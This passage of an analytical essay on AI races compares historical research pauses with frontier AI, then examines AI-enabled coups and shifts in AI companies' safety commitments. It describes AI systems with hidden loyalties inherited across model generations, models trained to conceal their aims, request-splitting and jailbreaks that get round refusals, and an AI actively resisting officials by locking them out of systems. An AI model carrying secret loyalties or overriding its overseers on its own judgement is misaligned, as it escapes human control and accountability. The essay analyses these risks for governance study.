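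Even if the case against Ivins is wrong, the spores in the letters probably came, directly or indirectly, from work meant to protect people from anthrax. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which the Fort Detrick institute had shared with other laboratories for defensive research.

If the FBI was right, a government with defensive aims employed someone who didn't share them, or who thought a few deaths would serve them. The institute's purpose didn't protect against that. The closest category in the five-part breakdown of risk is theft, in this case by an insider. A thief needed only a small sample, because bacteria multiply, much as someone stealing an AI model needs only a copy of its weights.

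Five deaths are terrible, but the defensive purpose probably did limit the damage, because a laboratory that studies vaccines, unlike the Soviet army, has no reason to fill warehouses with anthrax. A developer that wants a frontier AI model only for defence, however, needs the same full-strength system as one that wants to attack. Mythos Preview, for example, had no smaller version for defence. The number of people with access to such a model therefore matters more.

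After the anthrax letter attacks, the government spent far more on biodefence, so more people in more laboratories worked with dangerous germs. That may have been sensible, since there were real enemies to prepare for, but it also increased the number of places from which another such attack could come.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria. Some worried that they might give a harmless bacterium a gene that caused cancer, and that the bacterium might then spread among people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

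The signers' request applied to their own work. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, and the signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the main techniques. As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules. Most experiments could go ahead, with stricter containment for the riskier ones, and a few remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in America, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the harms people had feared did not appear.

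So competing scientists can stop together without a treaty or a police force. Several of these laboratories were racing for discoveries, and any of them might have got ahead by carrying on. But they gave up very little, because the pause lasted about seven months and everyone knew roughly when it would end. That also made the pause easy to forgive when the danger turned out to be smaller than the signers had thought.

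Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. Genentech's investors would probably have been less willing to accept a delay than a university department was. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg drew the lesson that scientists at public institutions should raise concerns early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late".

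The pause also did nothing to stop people who did not want to be careful. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was setting up laboratories to develop them using the same techniques.

### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It couldn't evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build one.

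Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that scientists shouldn't create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural proteins and DNA. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or miss them. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

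Most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell but stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024). The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how synthetic biologists who wanted to build these cells lost their enthusiasm when they began to talk with researchers in other fields. They had excellent intentions, but they had missed the danger because they knew less about immune systems and ecology than about making cells.

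Building mirror bacteria more carefully would not solve the problem either. Scientists could design them to survive only in a laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues point out that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and that other people could repeat the work without it.

They also put the burden of proof on the builders, arguing that nobody should make mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Amodei's promise to stop reverses that burden, since Anthropic will continue unless it comes to believe that building AI safely is impossible. Someone quite unsure about the danger would stop under the first rule and continue under the second.

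The warning persuaded many people quickly. In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar again, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Two of the original 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had halted. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that a German government advisory committee examined the analysis and supported its main findings. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits of mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition.

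But there is still no ban, nor the precautionary moratorium that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders won't pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

It isn't certain that everyone has stopped working on mirror organisms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that no group is known to be working on them, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, says that some laboratories have said they aim to make a mirror cell. Both could be true if the laboratories stated that goal years ago and have since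 dropped it.

Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and might make good medicines, so participants at a British government roundtable in January 2025 wanted them clearly distinguished from anything that can copy itself, according to the UK government's summary, *Mirror life*. Some scientists would stop earlier, before anyone makes certain key parts of a mirror cell. At a debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework meant to anticipate every danger. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asks for a global forum to define such lines well before anyone can cross them.

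Kalra and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise the United States to commit to not making mirror life "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it". They want it to work with China from the beginning, because an approach limited to allies might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This is nearly the opposite of the entente strategy. The advice makes sense because an American mirror bacterium would not defend against a Chinese one, and might kill Americans just as easily.

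### Which conditions AI developers lack

The two pauses by researchers had several advantages that AI developers don't have.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | A small field, mostly in universities | A handful of research groups | Several large companies in at least two countries |
| Money at stake | Little so far | Almost none | The companies' main business |
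| Nearest rival | Close behind, but also paused | At least a decade from success | A few months behind |
| Cost of stopping | Some months of research | Little that other methods can't provide | Medicines, other benefits and possibly security |

The small number of people involved may have mattered most. Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. People in a field like that know each other, read each other's papers and apply to the same funders, and anyone who broke the agreement would have trouble publishing the result. There aren't many frontier AI developers either, but they keep their most important work secret, and a company can profit from a model without publishing how it was made.

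AI companies also have shareholders and customers. Berg's colleagues could postpone an experiment and still draw their salaries, but an AI company that postpones a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks, and then the money to train its next model. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can bear some of this cost, but six weeks is a small part of even a short lead.

A government could change some of these conditions. The rules for recombinant DNA had force in America because one public agency paid for so much of the work. AI companies raise their money privately, so a government would have to restrain them by law instead. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might bring mirror bacteria closer. A large technology company could afford that, but has little reason to try because there is hardly anything to gain.

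Mirror life also has a fairly clear point of no return, the creation of a cell that can reproduce, though people disagree about how far short of it research should stop. AI has no such obvious line. A new model is usually a somewhat better version of a product that millions of people already use, and the training that makes it more useful may also make it more dangerous.

The lesson of these cases for AI developers depends heavily on whether having a dangerous system helps against someone else's. Germ weapons were little help against other germ weapons, and mirror bacteria would be no help against other mirror bacteria, so a country could give up either without first finding out whether its rival had. If Amodei is right that well-built AI can protect people from carelessly built AI, stopping alone is much more dangerous for an AI developer than it was for Nixon. But if Tegmark is right that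 nobody could control a superintelligent system, then having one would be no help against another, as with mirror bacteria, and a Chinese project to build one would be no reason for an American company to do the same.

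## Whether a democracy's own superintelligence would undo democracy

Suppose Tegmark is wrong and people can control a superintelligent system. An American project builds one before China does, and it obeys whoever gives it orders. Someone still has to give the orders, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this alone would probably undermine American democracy. Their argument has five steps:

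1. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage over every army that lacks it.
2. A few people would control the system: the heads of a company, the leader of a project or part of the national security establishment.
3. A system that can defeat China's army can also defeat resistance at home, so those few people would have a decisive advantage over all other Americans.
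4. Courts, Congress and voters could then restrain them only with their consent.
5. A race makes this worse, because the developers have to work fast and in secret, with no time for public debate about who should control the system.

If all five hold, winning the race would probably destroy what people were racing to protect.

Katzke and Futerman take the first step from people who favour racing, such as Aschenbrenner, and ask what else follows from it, without defending it themselves. In their view, superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if military capability jumped too fast for other countries to keep up and the system could overcome a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals would build their own systems and stay roughly level. The argument would then be much weaker, but so would the main reason for racing.

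### Which steps hold

However, AI could give an American president dominance at home even if it didn't give America dominance abroad. A government is already much stronger than its citizens, and it is restrained largely by the possibility that soldiers and officials may refuse to act against them. An AI system good enough to do the jobs of those soldiers and officials would remove that restraint, even if China had an equally good system.

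The third step doesn't hold for hydrogen bombs, which are of little use against opponents at home. It is more plausible for AI because hacking, surveillance, persuasion and planning can be used against fellow citizens as well as foreigners.

The second step is easier to change. If using the system required the agreement of people in several independent institutions, the country might have a decisive advantage without any small group having one. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines what could happen otherwise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, and the system defeats it. Congress demands control of the system, and DARPA refuses. But a system in a data centre starts with only the weapons it can hack, and soldiers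 could try to cut off its electricity. The head of the programme might need months to build or capture enough weapons, and whether anyone else can see what the system is doing matters a great deal during that time.

Katzke and Futerman say a system developed in a race would "necessarily" come about in secret. They also argue that America probably couldn't hide such a project from China, because its data centres, energy use and researchers would reveal it. Both claims can be true if everyone knows the project exists but few know how capable its system is or who can command it. The present race is a bit like that, since anyone can buy access to some of Anthropic's models, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence about how fast its research is accelerating.

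Even if all five steps hold, losing the race might still be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A country that considered these outcomes equally bad would build the superintelligence.

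But the example leaves out the danger to democracy at home. Let *x* be the chance that a system under control ends American democracy, and count that as equally bad. The total risk of building is then 10 per cent plus 90 per cent of *x*, which is more than 20 per cent once *x* exceeds about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks that Chinese dominance would be much worse than an American dictatorship, or that China is almost certain to build, could accept this and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman prefer that neither country race, and they think both would choose this if each could trust the other.

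### People who can refuse

A president who expects to lose the next election might declare an emergency and order the company that supplies the government's AI to help cancel the vote. Without AI, he would need lawyers to write the decree, officials to close the polling stations, technicians to shut down the registration systems, and police or soldiers to deal with the protests. Thousands of people would have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, stall or call a newspaper.

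Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could make the soldiers unnecessary. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

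The systems might be openly loyal to one leader. A president is commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that military robots obey him. If the army deployed the robots in a hurry, it might do so before anyone had decided what they should do when his orders conflicted with the law.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until the army bought systems that answered to him. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

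A small group might also have sole access to the best AI and use it to plan a coup or hack the army's robots, while potential opponents had only weaker systems. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army. Conventional coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

The president in the example might be able to keep power without armed robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap and loyal AI officials, he could investigate every donor to the opposition, enforce minor laws only against his critics, and replace uncooperative members of the electoral commission. He might then win the election and have no need to cancel it.

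Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, also worry about automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. But a free society needs a state that can enforce the law without being able to ignore it, and they also worry that companies and other private groups with powerful AI could leave the state too weak to govern.

Amodei also lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the reasons he gave in January 2026. The companies control large data centres and have the most expertise in using frontier models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom he said they could "brainwash". According to Reason (2026), two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised a similar worry as early as 2017, when they objected to a structure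 that would have let Elon Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

This complicates the example, because the company is also the president's main obstacle. A company that can defy a president who is cancelling an election may also be able to defy one who is lawfully trying to regulate it.

### Whether superintelligence requires central control

Some technologies may need authoritarian management whatever their owners believe. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that are merely more compatible with one. His clearest example of the first kind was the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that any country that has it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command. He thought democracies had to keep this form of control from spreading to the rest of society.

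The United States remained a democracy despite giving its president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. But a superintelligent system under the same kind of command might also do the work of officials, soldiers and much of the economy, which would make it very hard to limit the power of those in command.

AI may not require such a command. People can copy a model and run it in many places, so its owners can spread control widely. The pressure to centralise comes mostly from the danger, because the case for tightly controlling every copy gets stronger as the harm one copy could do increases.

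Katzke and Futerman take a bleaker view, citing Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's essay *Bounding Power* (2024). Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of bounding power, or arranging institutions so that nobody can rule as a despot. Superintelligence would be so powerful that effective bounds on it seem implausible. Without them, the best people could hope for might be an enlightened despot, which is what the framers of the American constitution wanted to avoid.

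This pessimism is reasonable if one person commands a single system and nobody else has anything comparable. But republics have long dealt with dangerous powers by dividing them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites Polybius, a Greek scholar of the second century BC, who attributed Rome's stability not simply to the virtue of Romans but to how its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check each other.

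### Whether markets and elections would survive

Goldstein and Salib are much more optimistic in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that markets and democracy would remain the best institutions in a world with transformative AI, and they compare people who expect disaster to Marx. Marx identified real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated power, but didn't foresee how markets and democratic governments would respond.

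Their case for elections draws on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. Suppose a government has $100 billion to spend on staying in office. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $100 million. A president who needs 50 million voters can give each only $2,000, so it makes more sense to fund roads, schools and research, which benefit many people at once. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change.

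But the theory explains only why a leader who needs votes tries to please voters, and the president in the example is trying to stop needing votes. If machines do the work of the people who could have refused to do it, his winning coalition might shrink to almost nobody.

Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to the fear that a government living on taxes from AI would neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. They reply that those governments own the oil themselves, sell it abroad and need few citizens to extract it. If citizens owned the AI, the government would still depend on them for revenue, and they could threaten to shut down production, much as workers go on strike today.

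In the example, the owners of AI could stop paying taxes when the president cancelled the vote. That might work if ownership were widespread, but he might order soldiers or robots to seize the data centres. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics could be extremely different if the government owned a single dominant system, which is what a Manhattan Project for AI would aim to build. They also think that if a private company owned all the AI, voters could have the government tax it or take it over, but this again assumes that elections still decide who governs.

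Another of their arguments draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites who fear a revolt promise to share their wealth, but nobody believes they will keep the promise once the danger has passed. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt hopeless, elites would have less reason to keep this bargain. Goldstein and Salib answer that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth.

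A president might hesitate to cancel an election in a country where ordinary people could make terrible weapons, but people could also use those weapons against each other. An AI workforce that bargained with the president for its own ends might also restrain the president, but that is close to what other people mean by loss of control.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that any institution would gain the uncontested military and economic dominance it would need to lock in its values forever. No institution ever has, and they see little reason for the many groups in a democracy to agree to create one that would. But a coup wouldn't need those groups to agree. Goldstein and Salib count guarding against AI-enabled coups among the good liberal proposals, and they focus mostly on which institutions would suit the far future. They make a good case that democracy would still be worth having in a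 world full of AI, but a weaker case that it would survive the transition.

### Several developers instead of one

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that, in the AI race, America can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, which carries no political penalty for an authoritarian government. It concludes that a democracy that centralises AI gives up its own advantage, plurality.

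For the president who wants to cancel an election, several developers could be an obstacle or an opportunity. Say each company has a 20 per cent chance of obeying him, regardless of what the others do. If there is only one company, he has a 20 per cent chance of getting help. If there are five and any one of them would be enough, his chance rises to 67 per cent, because he can keep asking until someone agrees. But if the government has divided its work equally among the five and he needs at least three of them, his chance falls to about 6 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and real companies wouldn't decide independently, since he would threaten all of them and each would watch the others.)

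Competition among AI companies protects an election mainly when overturning it would take more than one company's help. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A company that refuses to help may lose government business, a risk Anthropic faced in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

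Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to fall as training costs rise and as AI speeds up the leader's own research. Governments could prevent some mergers, but keeping five companies near the frontier also keeps them under pressure to hurry.

### Wide access or majority rule

If the president's opponents also had good AI, they could use it to challenge the decree in court, check his claims about the emergency and organise protests. "Democratic AI" can mean this kind of broad access, where many people use AI for different purposes, but it can also mean a single system that does what the majority wants.

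If 55 per cent of voters were frightened enough to support cancelling the election, an AI system under majority rule would help the president cancel it. If access to AI were wide instead, the other 45 per cent would still have AI to help them object. The majority-rule system might satisfy democratic values on the day of the vote, but it would help end them afterwards, and it would offer no protection for liberal values.

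Masley raises a similar problem with letting the public vote on a model's opinions. More Americans have a positive than a negative view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-owning Confederacy, and Masley is glad that the main AI models don't share that positive view.

If AI systems had votes of their own, people could make large numbers of AI voters who shared their preferences, and whoever could afford the most computing power could buy the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding systems that merely do what their owners want, or limiting AI's share of the total vote.

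Wide access has its own dangers. Even in arguing for openness, the Bulletin accepts that nobody can responsibly give an unverified stranger a system that could help make a pathogen. Forethought would restrict the most dangerous abilities but make general help with strategy and intellectual work available, ideally to the whole public. If public access were too risky, it would still want many people in the companies, their oversight bodies, the executive and the legislature to have that help.

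A government can also cut off access to AI models that depends on a company, as the Commerce Department did to foreign nationals in June 2026, and a president could try to do the same to his opponents. He couldn't switch off open-weight models already running on his opponents' own machines, but the same limit would apply to copies run by terrorists.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Anthropic already has a rule of this kind, under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes this rule and casts doubt on whether corporate ethics will survive commercial pressure.

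If the rule did survive, and the president directly asked for help cancelling the election, every copy of the system would refuse, in every ministry and every drone. He could promote a general who would comply, but he couldn't find a copy that would. In this respect AI could be a stronger check than human conscience. But an argument or jailbreak that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them.

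He might also divide the plan into smaller requests, each of which could be innocent. One copy could write a memo on emergency powers, another could list polling stations at risk of attack, and a third could plan where to send the police. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, so it wants developers to keep and review usage records as well as train models to refuse.

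The law may not be clear either. The president could use AI to write a careful legal justification, which one court might accept and another reject. Postponing an election is also sometimes right. New York called off a primary on 11 September 2001, after voting had begun, and held it two weeks later. A system that blocked a decision like that would be overruling elected officials on its own judgement, and voters couldn't remove it.

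It would be safer for the system to refuse to help the president than to actively resist him, for instance by locking him out of government computers. If it only refused, he would have to go back to asking lawyers, officials and soldiers, who could also refuse. But this works only if enough people still do those jobs or could return to them.

He could also demand a version without the refusals. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already have access to "helpful-only" models with few safeguards. It recommends security that even senior executives can't bypass, and independent audits that look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it.

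### Checks inside a central project

A government that put all frontier development into one project would lose the protection that competing suppliers provide, so it would need strong internal checks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or expand what a system may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Dissenters could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, in a process meant to resolve disputes, not just record them. The project would also prepare for an attempted power grab by insiders.

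In the example, the board could refuse to let the system access the election offices' computers. This would stop the president if he couldn't dismiss the board's members and the system wouldn't run without their approval. But if the system would obey anyone at the keyboard, he could send soldiers to the data centre and ignore the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would also send reports of dangerous capabilities to the board and to selected officials in the executive branch. That is sensible when the danger comes from the model, but those officials work for the president, so a warning about him would have to reach Congress or the courts.

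Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, and argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one state or by big technology companies. An American president can't dismiss the British or Japanese government, so if the system needed their approval to run, he would need accomplices abroad to misuse it. He might still seize any data centres on American soil. Belfield's plan would also eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, which might leave the president's opponents with no comparable AI of their own.

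Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks. It wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which is hard to do in a race. Congress would have to pass a law to create the board, allies would have to agree on who could approve what, and auditors would need better ways to find secret loyalties. Forethought hopes that powerful people will accept such limits while none of them knows who will be able to seize power. Once it is clear whose system will win, the owner of that system will have much less reason to agree.

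## Whether a company keeps its values under competition

Some AI companies accepted written limits early, when their systems were weak and they gave up little by doing so. Far more money is at stake now, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed some of their promises.

### Erosion and revision

Value erosion occurs when pressure, rather than better reasons, changes what an organisation is willing to do in a way its founders would have rejected. "Founders" means the founders as they were when they started the organisation, because their own values can erode too.

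A justified revision can look the same from outside as one made under competitive pressure. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as the harms people had feared failed to appear, which is what a sensible agency should do. The new rules might have read the same if it had relaxed them because biotechnology companies threatened to move abroad.

To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the organisation announced the change and said plainly what it was giving up, who gained from the change, and whether the organisation offered evidence it didn't have when it made the promise. The answers won't always settle the matter, because a good decision can also be profitable, and a company with good writers can present almost any change well.

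Competition can both pressure a company to break a promise and justify changing it. If rivals carry on regardless, a promise to stop may do less good than the company expected, which is a good reason to change it. But this is new information only if the company hadn't expected rivals to carry on. If it made the promise in order to hold firm under competition, facing competition doesn't show that the promise was a mistake.

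### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its 2018 Charter said that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A year later it set up a company that could take investment, but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the charity.

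In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted a different structure because it had to raise more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The following May, Altman described the replacement as "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The change took effect in October 2025 and removed the profit caps. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its board.

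OpenAI announced these changes at length. Investors and employees with shares gained most from them, and the main reason OpenAI gave was that investors wanted them. Altman argued more convincingly that a cap on investors' returns made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there are many good ones. Still, a cap reduces those returns only if the company makes enormous profits, which is the case it was meant for.

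OpenAI had also planned to end the charity's control, but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State officials therefore protected part of the founders' design that the company had been ready to give up.

The restructuring did not change OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project shares its values and is close enough to AGI, so it can keep the promise on paper indefinitely without acting on it. The mission in the charity's tax filings did change, from building AI that "safely benefits humanity" to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It is odd for an AI developer to drop the word "safely", but the later wording goes back to the Charter, so the change is weak evidence that OpenAI's values have eroded.

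### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The applications Google said it would not pursue included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

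In February 2025 Google removed the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They didn't say which promises Google had dropped, and journalists worked that out by comparing the old and new pages.

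The reason they gave supports only part of the change. Someone who wants democracies to lead in AI might well want them to have AI weapons, and the war in Ukraine had strengthened the case for them since 2018. It is much harder to see why that goal would require surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also stood to gain military customers, and that July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

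Hassabis illustrates why the definition refers to founders as they once were. When he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Eleven years later he co-signed the blog post explaining why Google was dropping the pledge. He may have learned something in between, but the post doesn't make clear what.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

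The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels and left the higher levels mostly undefined. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

Anthropic widened the exceptions over time. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. In the February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following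 them unilaterally".

Anthropic made smaller changes in between. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop, and later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may be right, but the exclusion also made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet.

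Other changes went the opposite way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to demand external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic does well on openness. It published the rewrite with a long explanation and keeps every earlier version online with the changes marked. It also gained from the change, because the old promise could have halted its business. That same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

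As for new evidence, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests had turned out more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
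- Governments had done little. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made no real headway at the federal level.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

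The slowness of governments is new information, because Anthropic had hoped they would act by the time the dangerous levels arrived. The other two reasons are weaker grounds for dropping a promise to pause. Ambiguous tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. If adequate safeguards are impossible, the old policy required a pause.

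Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, which mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic describes a world where careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise in anticipation of the pressure. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would change his mind once he heard the Sirens.

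Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will make one too or wait. The first case may rarely arise, because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The second requires even the least careful competitor to be able to make that argument. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which may be sincere but isn't a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

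This looks like both revision and erosion. Anthropic was candid and had learned something, but it was also freed from a promise at about the time when keeping it might have begun to hurt the company.

### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The company had turned down Saudi money the year before, and Amodei had argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic's next funding round, in September 2025, included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

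Amodei argued that without the region's money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He saw no inconsistency in wanting a rule against something and reluctantly doing it once the rule had failed. He distinguished a purely financial stake from giving authoritarian governments control of large data centres, which he still opposed.

The distinction is fair. A fund with a small stake doesn't set the terms on which AI enters the world, so Anthropic didn't flatly break the earlier principle. But the public learned of the decision from a leak, and competition for capital was the main reason for it. Amodei recognised that the prospect of further investment could give these states "soft power" over the company. He planned to take what he could get without conditions and refuse if they asked for more. This plan depends on Anthropic being willing to refuse later, when it may need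 the money more.

Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The difference has to come from customers or investors. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible".

But investors don't always get their way. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a meeting with investors and advisers where a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused on the spot because the technology raised more existential questions. One investor called him more like a religious leader than a chief executive, and others complained that he wouldn't take advice even from experienced people in the industry.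 He doesn't behave like someone investors control, though whether that is reassuring depends on how much one trusts him.

### Changes that nobody announces

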